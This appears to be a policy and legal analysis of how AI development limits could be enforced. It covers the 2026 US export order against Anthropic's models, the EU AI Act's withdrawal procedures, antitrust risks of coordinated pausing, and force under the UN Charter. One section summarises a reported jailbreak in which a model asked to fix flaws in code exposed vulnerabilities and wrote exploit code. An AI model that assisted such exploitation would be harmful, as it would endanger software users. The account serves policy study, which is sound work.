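Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) inform a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Such a notice, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, takes effect immediately and without public consultation.

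Lutnick cited the risk of such diversion and threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply. But the regulation he relied on concerns a short list of countries, while his order covered foreigners from every country, including close allies.

Lawyers also doubted that using a hosted model counts as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 BIS advised that giving remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

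Under the same regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if somebody "releases" it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is a considerable stretch to say Anthropic releases a model by answering a question, since the user never sees the weights or the source code. The government could reply that distillation lets users extract much of what the model can do. The essay responds that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program with enough effort, yet the rules do not treat sharing such a program with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

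Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's position more plausible. Export law defines technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might qualify as technology. Even then, a ban on all access would make sense only if Anthropic's safeguards failed to block such answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did. The model's weights are a clearer case of controlled technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would mainly affect foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the fault.

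No court ruled on the government's legal theory, so the government could use it again. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

The United States probably had a stronger case under international law. Few states, if any, had a treaty right to an American company's newest model, and the WTO's agreement on services has a security exception.

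### The evidence behind the order

The letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The technique involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it. Anthropic called the technique narrow and said it had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known and relatively simple. It also argued that no developer could make a model impossible to jailbreak, so applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly every new release.

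The technique came from researchers at Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

The government's supporters gave a much more alarming account. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or take the model down. According to CEPA (2026), a research centre on transatlantic policy, Anthropic said it had received a 90-minute ultimatum without technical details. Both accounts come from interested parties, and Anthropic was testing its own product. But Anthropic, unlike the government, published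 results that others could try to reproduce.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under-secretary in charge of BIS, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter, S&P Global (2026) reports. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said that an "is informed" letter did not need their approval. One department could therefore impose the restriction alone, although several would have had a say in granting exceptions.

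Four members of the House, two from each party, had asked Lutnick on 18 June whether other public models had the same capability and whether his department had applied the same standard to all of them. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether Anthropic got a chance to fix the problem first, and what it would have to do to get the order lifted. An authorising body should have to answer all of these questions before it withdraws a model. The question about other models matters most, because withdrawing one of several equally capable models hardly reduces the danger.

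The answers would also help people judge the motive. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the export order when it came. The order may still have been justified, but outsiders had no good way to tell, because a government already in a dispute with the company had decided alone, on evidence it did not share.

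### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number of organisations at around 100. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained restricted. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

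He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often, and Anthropic passed these to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

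Lutnick credited Anthropic with agreeing to detect and address security risks, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials. Other developers therefore cannot tell what they would have to do to get a similar order lifted. An authorising body should state in each order the conditions for lifting it, such as a test the model has to pass.

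The episode also put pressure on developers to take part in a voluntary scheme. An executive order of 2 June had invited them to share new models with the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit a model's distribution if they did not share it.

### The cost to other countries

Foreign customers, whom nobody had accused of anything, lost access to both models, as did American customers. Hospitals, banks and software companies abroad had no hearing and no procedure for requesting an exemption from Washington. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order. CEPA's commentary argued that the order hurt defenders most, because they find and fix flaws in code every day, while attackers could turn to Chinese models that the order did not cover.

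The European Commission responded that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* collects reactions from European researchers, who disagreed about how Europe should respond. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to build and run capable models of its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that Europe could compete and proposed securing access through contracts, investments in data centres and credible trade threats.

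Both remedies would affect later enforcement. If Europe had its own frontier models, the United States could no longer cut off its access, but an authorising body would have more developers to monitor. If contracts guaranteed access, a future shutdown would be a breach of contract rather than an unfriendly act, unless the contracts exempted measures that an authorising body had approved. Governments negotiating such contracts would do well to include that exemption.

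### What the European Union can do together

The European Union's 27 members have given the European Commission the power to restrict general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build products on. Under Article 88 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, only the Commission can enforce the duties of companies that provide these models. A national authority that is worried about a model can ask the Commission to act.

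The Commission acts through its AI Office, following the steps in Articles 89 to 93. The office monitors providers, and companies that build on a model can complain about its developer. A panel of independent scientists can warn the office if it suspects a model poses a concrete risk across the Union. The Commission can then demand documents and, after consulting a board of national representatives, test the model itself, through an API or with access to the source code.

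If the Commission considers it necessary and appropriate, it can ask the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that the tests revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 93 calls this a "request", but a provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of one of the riskiest models offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. The provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before a decision, but the Commission can shorten this period in an emergency.

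Anthropic's promises to the US government resemble an offer of commitments under Article 93. But a binding commitment under that article would rest on a formal decision, and the company would know which problem it had settled.

The AI Act does not cap training compute. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk, meaning risk large enough to affect the whole Union. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The MIRI draft would set an international cap of 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of that threshold. A company could break that cap without breaking European law, and the Union would have to write the cap into the Act before the Commission could enforce it.

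Withdrawing a model under the Act removes it only from the European market. The developer could keep training and serving customers elsewhere, although losing a market of about 450 million people would be a serious penalty. The Commission can make a provider stop distributing published weights, but it is no better able than anyone else to retrieve copies already downloaded.

The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. As of early December, it does not appear to have publicly used them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so nobody knows how long the steps take in practice.

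### National bans that others can challenge

The Act treats AI models differently from AI systems, which are finished products that contain models, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. National authorities supervise most systems, but the AI Office supervises those made by the developer of the underlying model, including many chatbots.

Under Article 79, if a national authority finds that a system presents a risk and breaks the Act, it tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system. If the company fails to do so in time, the authority must provisionally restrict the system in its own country and notify the Commission and the other member states, which can then object. Under Article 80, the authority can also reassess a product that a company has classified as low-risk to avoid the stricter rules, and require the company to comply with those rules.

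The 2024 text sets these deadlines:

| Step | Most breaches | Practices the Act bans outright |
|---|---|---|
| The company corrects the fault | 15 working days at most | 15 working days at most |
| Another member or the Commission objects | Three months from notification | 30 days from notification |
| The Commission decides, if anyone objected | Six months from notification | 60 days from notification |

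Amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved several dates in the EU AI Act, so anyone relying on those dates should check the current consolidated text. The main duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 and August 2028, so authorities have few breaches of those duties to act on until then. No national ban appears to have gone through the whole safeguard procedure yet.

If the Commission upholds a national measure against an AI system, every member state must restrict the system. If the Commission rejects the measure, the country that imposed it must lift it. If nobody objects by the deadline, the law treats the measure as justified, and the other member states must also take appropriate steps.

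Any one member can act first, and any other can force a review, but none can block the measure. Letting a single member act produces many mistakes, as in the example of the five judges, but here a mistake at first affects only one national market, and the Commission can reverse it. The rule on silence is riskier. Small authorities have many other notifications to read, so a poorly reasoned ban could spread through the Union because nobody examined it in time.

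An AI treaty could borrow this sequence for hosted models, with much shorter deadlines. The dispute over Fable 5 ended in 18 days, before the shortest objection period would have run out. A party could provisionally order a model's withdrawal within its own territory and send its evidence to the other parties the same day. The other parties might have three days to object, and the authorising body a further week to decide. Since companies can withdraw hosted models in hours and restore them almost as quickly, a mistaken order would do limited damage. The treaty would need a different rule for weights that a developer is about to publish, because a delay of a few days could make the order useless.

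### Certifying states instead of companies

The Commission can close a market to a company's model. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes closing markets to products from states that fail to regulate their developers. States would create an International AI Organization to set minimum standards and check whether each state's laws and regulators met them. The organisation would certify states, and each state would license and supervise its own companies.

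Members would enforce the standards by refusing to import goods from uncertified states if the goods contained AI or were made with it. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those states. Trager and colleagues suggest making both refusals a condition of certification, so a state that continued this trade would risk losing its own certificate.

The proposal draws on the existing organisations for civil aviation and shipping and on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The task force publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere become more careful about dealing with them. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that a listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of a country's GDP. The list does not ban anything, but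 banks respond because they fear fines and losses, so the task force does not need military force or a Security Council vote.

Inspections for certification are also less intrusive. Foreign officials would examine a regulator's powers, staff and past decisions, and would have less need to enter a company's data centres, which governments guard closely. However, a competent regulator can still miss a secret training run, or agree to overlook one. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, not military projects.

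Losing a certificate would hurt every AI company in the country, including those that had kept to the rules. Customs officers would also struggle to apply the ban. They can recognise a chatbot, but they couldn't tell from a finished car whether an engineer had used an uncertified model to design part of it. A first version of the ban could cover only hosted models and software, where the supplier is easier to identify.

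A small country would also be far easier to decertify than the United States or China. Few governments could realistically refuse all American software, because their industries use many tools from American companies. A warning stage like the grey list would make it easier to begin action against a powerful state, because members could ask for changes before anyone had to stop trading.

The WTO has already ruled on a similar scheme. In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the way the United States applied the ban, partly because it excluded even shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if they came from an uncertified country. The United States then accepted programmes that differed from its own but were comparably effective, and negotiated seriously with the countries affected.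 In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised version.

An AI scheme would stand a better chance if it followed that ruling. It would accept different national laws that achieved the same protection, and it would let a developer in an uncertified state sell its model after independent inspectors had inspected that developer's training. This exception would spare companies that kept to the limit, but it would also reduce the pressure on their government to supervise other developers.

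## What one developer may do against another

The rival company in the opening example has kept to the compute limit and may lose customers to the company that broke it. Its engineers may also be the first to suspect a breach, because they can estimate how much compute a competitor's new model needed. But a company has no public power to demand entry to a rival's data centre, impose a fine or order a shutdown, even if both companies promised to respect the same limit. OpenAI wrote in June 2026 that democratic governments must set the rules for AI, "not private companies acting alone", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

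### Acting alone

A company can publish its evidence against a rival, but it risks a defamation suit if it is wrong, and a claim for stealing trade secrets if it obtained the rival's internal records from an employee. American law protects an individual who confidentially gives a trade secret to an official to report a suspected violation of the law, but not someone who gives it to a competitor. Even a report to an official may not be protected if the rival exceeded a purely voluntary limit, because that may not violate any law.

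Where a regulator has authority, reporting a rival to it is therefore safer. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, requires the state's emergency services office to take reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers. Rival developers can also complain together, because the US Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competition law does not punish companies for jointly petitioning the government, unless the petition is a sham.

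A developer can sue another for breach of contract only if the two have a contract, and most safety promises are public statements that no other company can enforce. Even with a binding pact, the developer suing would struggle to prove how much money the breach cost it. It would do better to ask for an injunction, a court order to stop the training run. But 10,000 chips need only 2.9 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, and a hearing could easily come later than that. A pact between competitors might also break competition law, in which case a court could refuse to enforce it.

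A company can usually stop supplying a rival. The US Supreme Court held in 1919 that a business may choose its customers, provided it is not trying to create or maintain a monopoly. In August 2025 Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to its Claude models, saying that OpenAI had broken terms that forbid customers from using the models to build competing services. Anthropic said OpenAI could still have access for safety tests and comparisons. A developer that loses one supplier can often turn to another, so cutting off supply rarely stops a training run.

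In Europe a dominant company has less freedom to refuse to deal with another company, particularly if it controls something rivals cannot do without. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the European Commission adopted new guidance on unlawful exclusion by dominant companies.

The company can also leave the pact, if the pact's terms allow. Anthropic has offered to slow down or pause only if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, so it would presumably resume work if one of them cheated. The threat of leaving gives the others a reason to comply. But if Anthropic carried it out, two companies would be exceeding the limit.

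Breaking into a rival's systems is illegal whatever the rival has done. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the British Computer Misuse Act have no exception for a company that hacks a competitor to stop a dangerous project. Bills introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have given victims of hacking a limited defence for pursuing their attackers. Neither bill became law, and they would not have protected a company whose complaint was that a rival had trained too large a model.

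### Promises made at the White House

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It sets no caps, so a signatory could train a model of any size without breaching it.

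The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, might still be able to act on a broken promise. Its founding statute prohibits deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. The FTC has applied this prohibition to voluntary codes before. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million over its tracking of users of Apple's browser, and one of the FTC's charges was that Google had misrepresented its compliance with an advertising industry code.

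The FTC could seek a fine in that case only because Google was already under an earlier order. For a first deception, it would normally obtain an order to stop, and could seek penalties only if the company breached that order. It would also need a specific claim to test. It would be easier to act against a company that told customers an outside auditor had approved its controls, when no auditor had seen them, than against one whose controls merely worked badly.

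A competitor can sue over false advertising under a separate law, the Lanham Act, if the falsehood hurt its sales or reputation. Signing an accord beside the president may not count as advertising, but repeating the accord's promises in a sales brochure probably would.

### Why rivals take a greater risk together

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to restrict output, as illegal per se, which means they condemn them without considering their justification. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause in AI development has exactly the form of an agreement to restrict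 output.

If several developers instead cut off a company that had broken a limit, a court might call it a group boycott. In a similar case from the 1930s, a guild of American dress designers refused to sell to shops that also stocked copies of their designs. The guild had investigators and a tribunal to hear complaints. The US Supreme Court ruled against the guild in 1941, holding that the designers could not have combined in this way even if copying had been unlawful.

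A boycott can be illegal even if it enforces a safety standard. The American Gas Association tested heaters and refused its seal to one made by Radiant Burners, and gas suppliers in the association would not provide gas for heaters without the seal. Radiant said its heater was safer than approved models and that its competitors had influenced the tests. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that these allegations, if proved, would amount to an illegal boycott. The Court has since softened the rule. Under a 1985 decision, judges condemn a boycott automatically mainly when the group has market power or controls something its target needs to compete. A group of leading AI developers might well meet that test if it withheld the best coding models.

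The nearest current example also involves copying. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese companies that imitate their models. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, would not comment on the case but said that his team watched such collaboration. The three companies can probably lawfully share ways to recognise accounts that collect answers for distillation. An agreement to refuse service to a particular Chinese company would look much more like the dress designers' boycott.

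### The safety defence

Developers would argue that they were preventing a disaster. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers, which barred its members from bidding against each other on price, made a similar argument to the Supreme Court, claiming that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided, when it passed that law, that competition was good for the public, so an industry could not exempt itself by arguing that competition was dangerous.

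The engineers' case may not settle the question for AI. Felstead notes that the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who neither buy nor sell the product. A client who hires a cheap engineer at least has some choice about the risk. A court might therefore be more lenient towards a monitored pause that begins only after a model fails a safety test.

Even then, a plaintiff who has shown harm to competition can win under the rule of reason if a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit. Sharing test results, for example, restricts competition less than stopping work. Developers who agreed to stop work would have to show that sharing results alone would not have been enough, perhaps because each company would have read them and carried on.

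Few companies would want to test the defence in court, because successful plaintiffs recover three times their losses. Suppose five developers pause for three months, and a jury finds that the weaker competition cost customers $1 billion. The developers would owe $3 billion. Customers could collect all of it from one developer, which could not make the other four pay their shares. State attorneys general can sue as well, whatever the federal government promises. According to The Legal 500, a lawsuit already accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow progress.

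### European law

The European Union's main rule on cartels, Article 101 of its founding treaty, covers AI pacing more directly than the Sherman Act. Article 101 forbids, among others, agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". Any such agreement is automatically void, and the Commission can fine each company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

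In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they knew how to do so. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. AI developers would be slowing a technology to make it safer, whereas the carmakers held back one that reduced pollution. But the developers' agreement would also restrict technical development, so they would still need a justification.

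Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows an agreement that restricts competition if it meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and not make it possible to eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. A short joint pause to fix a dangerous fault might meet all four. A permanent joint cap on capability would be hard to justify under the last two.

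Developers would not escape competition law by avoiding a signed contract. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that a senior Commission official, speaking about pricing software, said the Union can pursue companies without proving a formal agreement, because evidence of concerted practices or an exchange of information is enough. Two developers that exchanged their training schedules and then slowed down could face the same argument.

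### Coordinated pausing

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed an early scheme for developers to stop together. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and the others learn of the result. They pause work on similar models while researchers study and reduce the danger, and everybody resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The scheme has four versions:

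| Version | What makes developers pause | Risk under American competition law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure on each developer | Low if each really decides alone |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | High, as a restriction of output |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor, with which each developer has a separate contract | Moderate, because one company's failed test stops another's work |
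| Legal requirement | A law | Low, because companies are obeying the law |

Voluntary pausing avoids the legal problem only if the developers have no agreement, and courts can infer an agreement from conduct. In the 1930s a cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all of them as recipients and demanded restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The distributors largely complied. In 1939 the Supreme Court found a conspiracy because each had known that the plan needed the others and had joined in. A plaintiff would rely on that case if one AI company publicly invited its rivals to slow down, they welcomed the idea, and all of them then slowed down.

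Rivals can trust an agreement to pause more if it includes notification, verification and penalties for cheating. But Felstead points out that these features also prove the agreement exists and record its terms. The developers' lawyers may therefore advise them to make the agreement vaguer, which would make it easier to break.

A mutual auditor could make the evidence more reliable, because no developer would judge its rival's model. It is harder to justify legally why a failure at one company should stop work at another that has passed every test. The safest contract would require the auditor to test each developer's model separately and pause only those that fail. This would make the scheme slower, since a model similar to one that failed could train for several more days before the auditor tested it.

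All four versions cover when developers pause in more detail than what happens to one that refuses. A company that resumes work early would lose its reputation or face a contract claim, and the others could respond by resuming too. Only the legal version would give a public authority the power to make the company stop.

### A request to slow down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes slowing the rate of improvement without halting training, so that developers have time to make each model safe. His plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to do without waiting for others. Frontier companies in democratic countries then agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate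 with authoritarian ones.

Only the first step avoids competition law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes what the second could involve. For example, a developer whose model reached a certain skill at hacking would need specified safety certificates before continuing. Companies might also limit training compute or the use of AI to build better AI. Amodei acknowledged that some of this was legally difficult, and suggested government mediation or waivers of competition law. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the request within hours of the essay's publication on 12 September.

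Three days later FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an exemption from competition law. The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, who did not want "a small group of commercially aligned companies" to write the rules. Gomez has a commercial interest in the matter, because limits agreed by the leading developers could hold back smaller companies such as his.

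Other current and former officials thought the existing law was flexible enough. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects these statements and notes that they apply much better to some activities than to others. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department announced that competitors could usually share technical information about cyberattacks. Sharing details of a jailbreak is very similar to sharing that kind of information, but agreeing on when to release a model is not.

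The companies also seem to want different things. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI needed no waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, but those talks apparently did not include a joint slowdown. Koenig (2026) reported in October, in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a joint slowdown. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether coordinating the pace of new capabilities needed special protection.

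### What would reduce the risk

A statute would help most. If Congress required every frontier developer to stop at a stated capability, obeying would not be a conspiracy, and a rival could report a breach and leave the punishment to the government. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely to happen soon. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes Amodei as saying that regulation is the most effective way to slow development because it reaches companies that refuse to cooperate.

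A binding government order protects a company in much the same way if the law authorises it, but encouragement from officials does not. In 1940 oil companies told the Supreme Court that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to raise prices. The court answered that only the procedure set by Congress could give them immunity. The president's support for a private agreement to slow AI would give developers equally weak protection.

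Congress has created one such procedure for emergencies. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies to meet a threat to national defence. The attorney general must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose, and participants then have a defence for actions that follow the agreement. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the procedure to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. The procedure might cover a short joint pause after a serious AI incident, but no court has considered that use.

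An older exemption for joint research would offer less protection. Companies that register a joint research venture pay actual rather than treble damages if they lose an antitrust suit, and courts must judge the venture under the rule of reason. This suits a shared programme of safety tests. But the law generally does not protect a promise to limit a member's other research, and a pacing agreement depends on that promise.

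In late 2026, Congress was considering a narrower exemption, proposed by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* relays a report that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. Lawmakers were still negotiating that bill when Lau, Frame and colleagues published *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* on 1 December. As described, the exemption would help developers work together to discover a breach, but not to respond to it.

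Guidance from the FTC and the Justice Department is quicker than legislation but gives less protection. The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, they began a public inquiry into replacing them in February 2026 and had issued no replacement by the summer. Lawfare published a proposal for new guidance in which the agencies would promise to judge honest safety research under the rule of reason. Companies can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter stating whether the department currently intends to challenge it. Neither guidance nor a letter stops a customer or a state from suing.

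The developers could also leave the decision to a body that is truly independent of them. North Carolina's dental board, a state agency run mostly by dentists, ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that the board had no antitrust immunity, because competitors controlled it and the state did not actively supervise it. An AI council dominated by developers would face the same objection.

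Payment from a developer can also weaken an evaluator's independence. A hostile opinion article in The American Conservative reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An evaluator with such a contract might hesitate to fail its client's model, or be too ready to fail a competitor's. Funding evaluators through a levy on all developers, and having a public body choose them, would remove much of that pressure.

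The body should also give the accused company a hearing. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their telephone lines to a Texas broker without explaining why. Securities law gave the exchange some power to discipline people, but only after notice and a chance to reply. Under the aviation rule that bars a defiant airline from countries' airspace, a public body decides on the ban and governments enforce it, so competing airlines do neither. AI developers would be safest with the same arrangement.

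### OpenAI and Cursor

On 28 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a popular tool for writing software with AI. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, had just completed its $60 billion purchase of the start-up behind Cursor, as Shah and Kalia reported. OpenAI proposed to end access on 12 November and to give Cursor no new models, including the forthcoming Astra, in the meantime.

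OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) gives a reason that sounds like enforcement. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. It added that more capable models gave it greater responsibility for how customers used them.

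OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withdraw from Cursor. SpaceX wanted Cursor to compete with coding tools such as OpenAI's Codex, and SpaceX and Cursor were already training a model together, according to Fortune (2026). IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) describes the withdrawal as a competitive move that strengthens Codex.

OpenAI did not have to prove either reason, because its contract let it cancel within a limited period after Cursor changed owners, whether or not anyone had broken the terms. Most of the law on boycotts also does not apply, because OpenAI acted alone. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed to drop Cursor together, their decision would have been much harder to justify legally.

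### Telling enforcement from competition

An outsider cannot read a company's motives, but can compare what it did with what an honest enforcer would probably do:

| Question | An honest enforcer | OpenAI's treatment of Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| Which rule did someone break? | A limit that both sides had accepted | OpenAI's own contracts and terms |
| Who broke it? | The company losing access | Twitter and xAI, with no breach by Cursor alleged |
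| Who checked the facts? | Somebody with nothing to gain | OpenAI, though it cites Musk's testimony |
| What stops? | The dangerous use | Cursor's own supply, while developers can still connect with their own accounts |
| How can access return? | By meeting stated conditions | OpenAI announced no conditions |

OpenAI's decision looks like an ordinary commercial choice in nearly every respect, including the notice it gave. To help developers who relied on its models, OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the most its contract provided for. A company that feared imminent misuse would be unlikely to have allowed so much time. Withholding Astra immediately fits the safety explanation better, because the newest model is presumably the most dangerous, but it is also the model a competitor would most want.

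The fact that an enforcer would profit from a measure is little reason by itself to distrust it. Almost any measure that stops a developer helps its rivals, so a rule that distrusted every enforcer with something to gain would disqualify the whole industry. Suppliers have mixed interests too. According to aicentral, Microsoft owns roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI, so it has a reason to welcome a finding against an OpenAI competitor that rents Microsoft's servers.

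How a company treats customers that do not compete with it is better evidence of its motives. If OpenAI had found the same violations at a hospital group and a competitor, but had only warned the hospital group while cutting off the competitor, safety would be a poor explanation for the difference. Outsiders seldom see records of how a company handles violations. A pact could require each developer to log every serious violation of its terms and its response, and to let an independent reviewer compare the cases in confidence.

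The pact could also require a developer to send its evidence to that reviewer within a day of cutting off a competitor for breaking an agreed limit. If the reviewer did not confirm the breach within ten days, the developer would have to restore access or stop calling the measure enforcement. The developer could still end the contract for commercial reasons where the law allowed.

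## Force and sabotage without prior authorisation

A company that breaks into a rival's systems commits a crime, whatever the rival has done. When a state sabotages or bombs a foreign data centre, the main law that applies is the UN Charter, which permits force in only a few situations, and a breach of an agreed limit on AI is not one of them. Several proposals would still let a single government act first and explain afterwards, because a training run can finish before any council meets.

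### The ban on force and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. A government may use force abroad if the state concerned consents, if the Security Council authorises it, or in self-defence. The Council could treat a very large training run as a threat to the peace, but the United States and China can each veto that decision. After a veto, the General Assembly can meet within 24 hours under the 1950 "Uniting for Peace" resolution and recommend measures, including force. The Assembly cannot order these measures, and lawyers disagree about whether its recommendation would make a strike lawful.

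Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The defending state must report its action to the Security Council immediately, and its force must be necessary and proportionate. Training a model is not an armed attack, even if it exceeds the cap. The state would have to argue that somebody will use the finished model to attack it, or that the model will escape control and cause as much harm as an attack would. The second argument fits the Charter badly, because an accident is not an armed attack, even if it endangers everybody. Pleading necessity, a narrow defence that can excuse some peaceful measures, would not help either, because it cannot excuse aggression.

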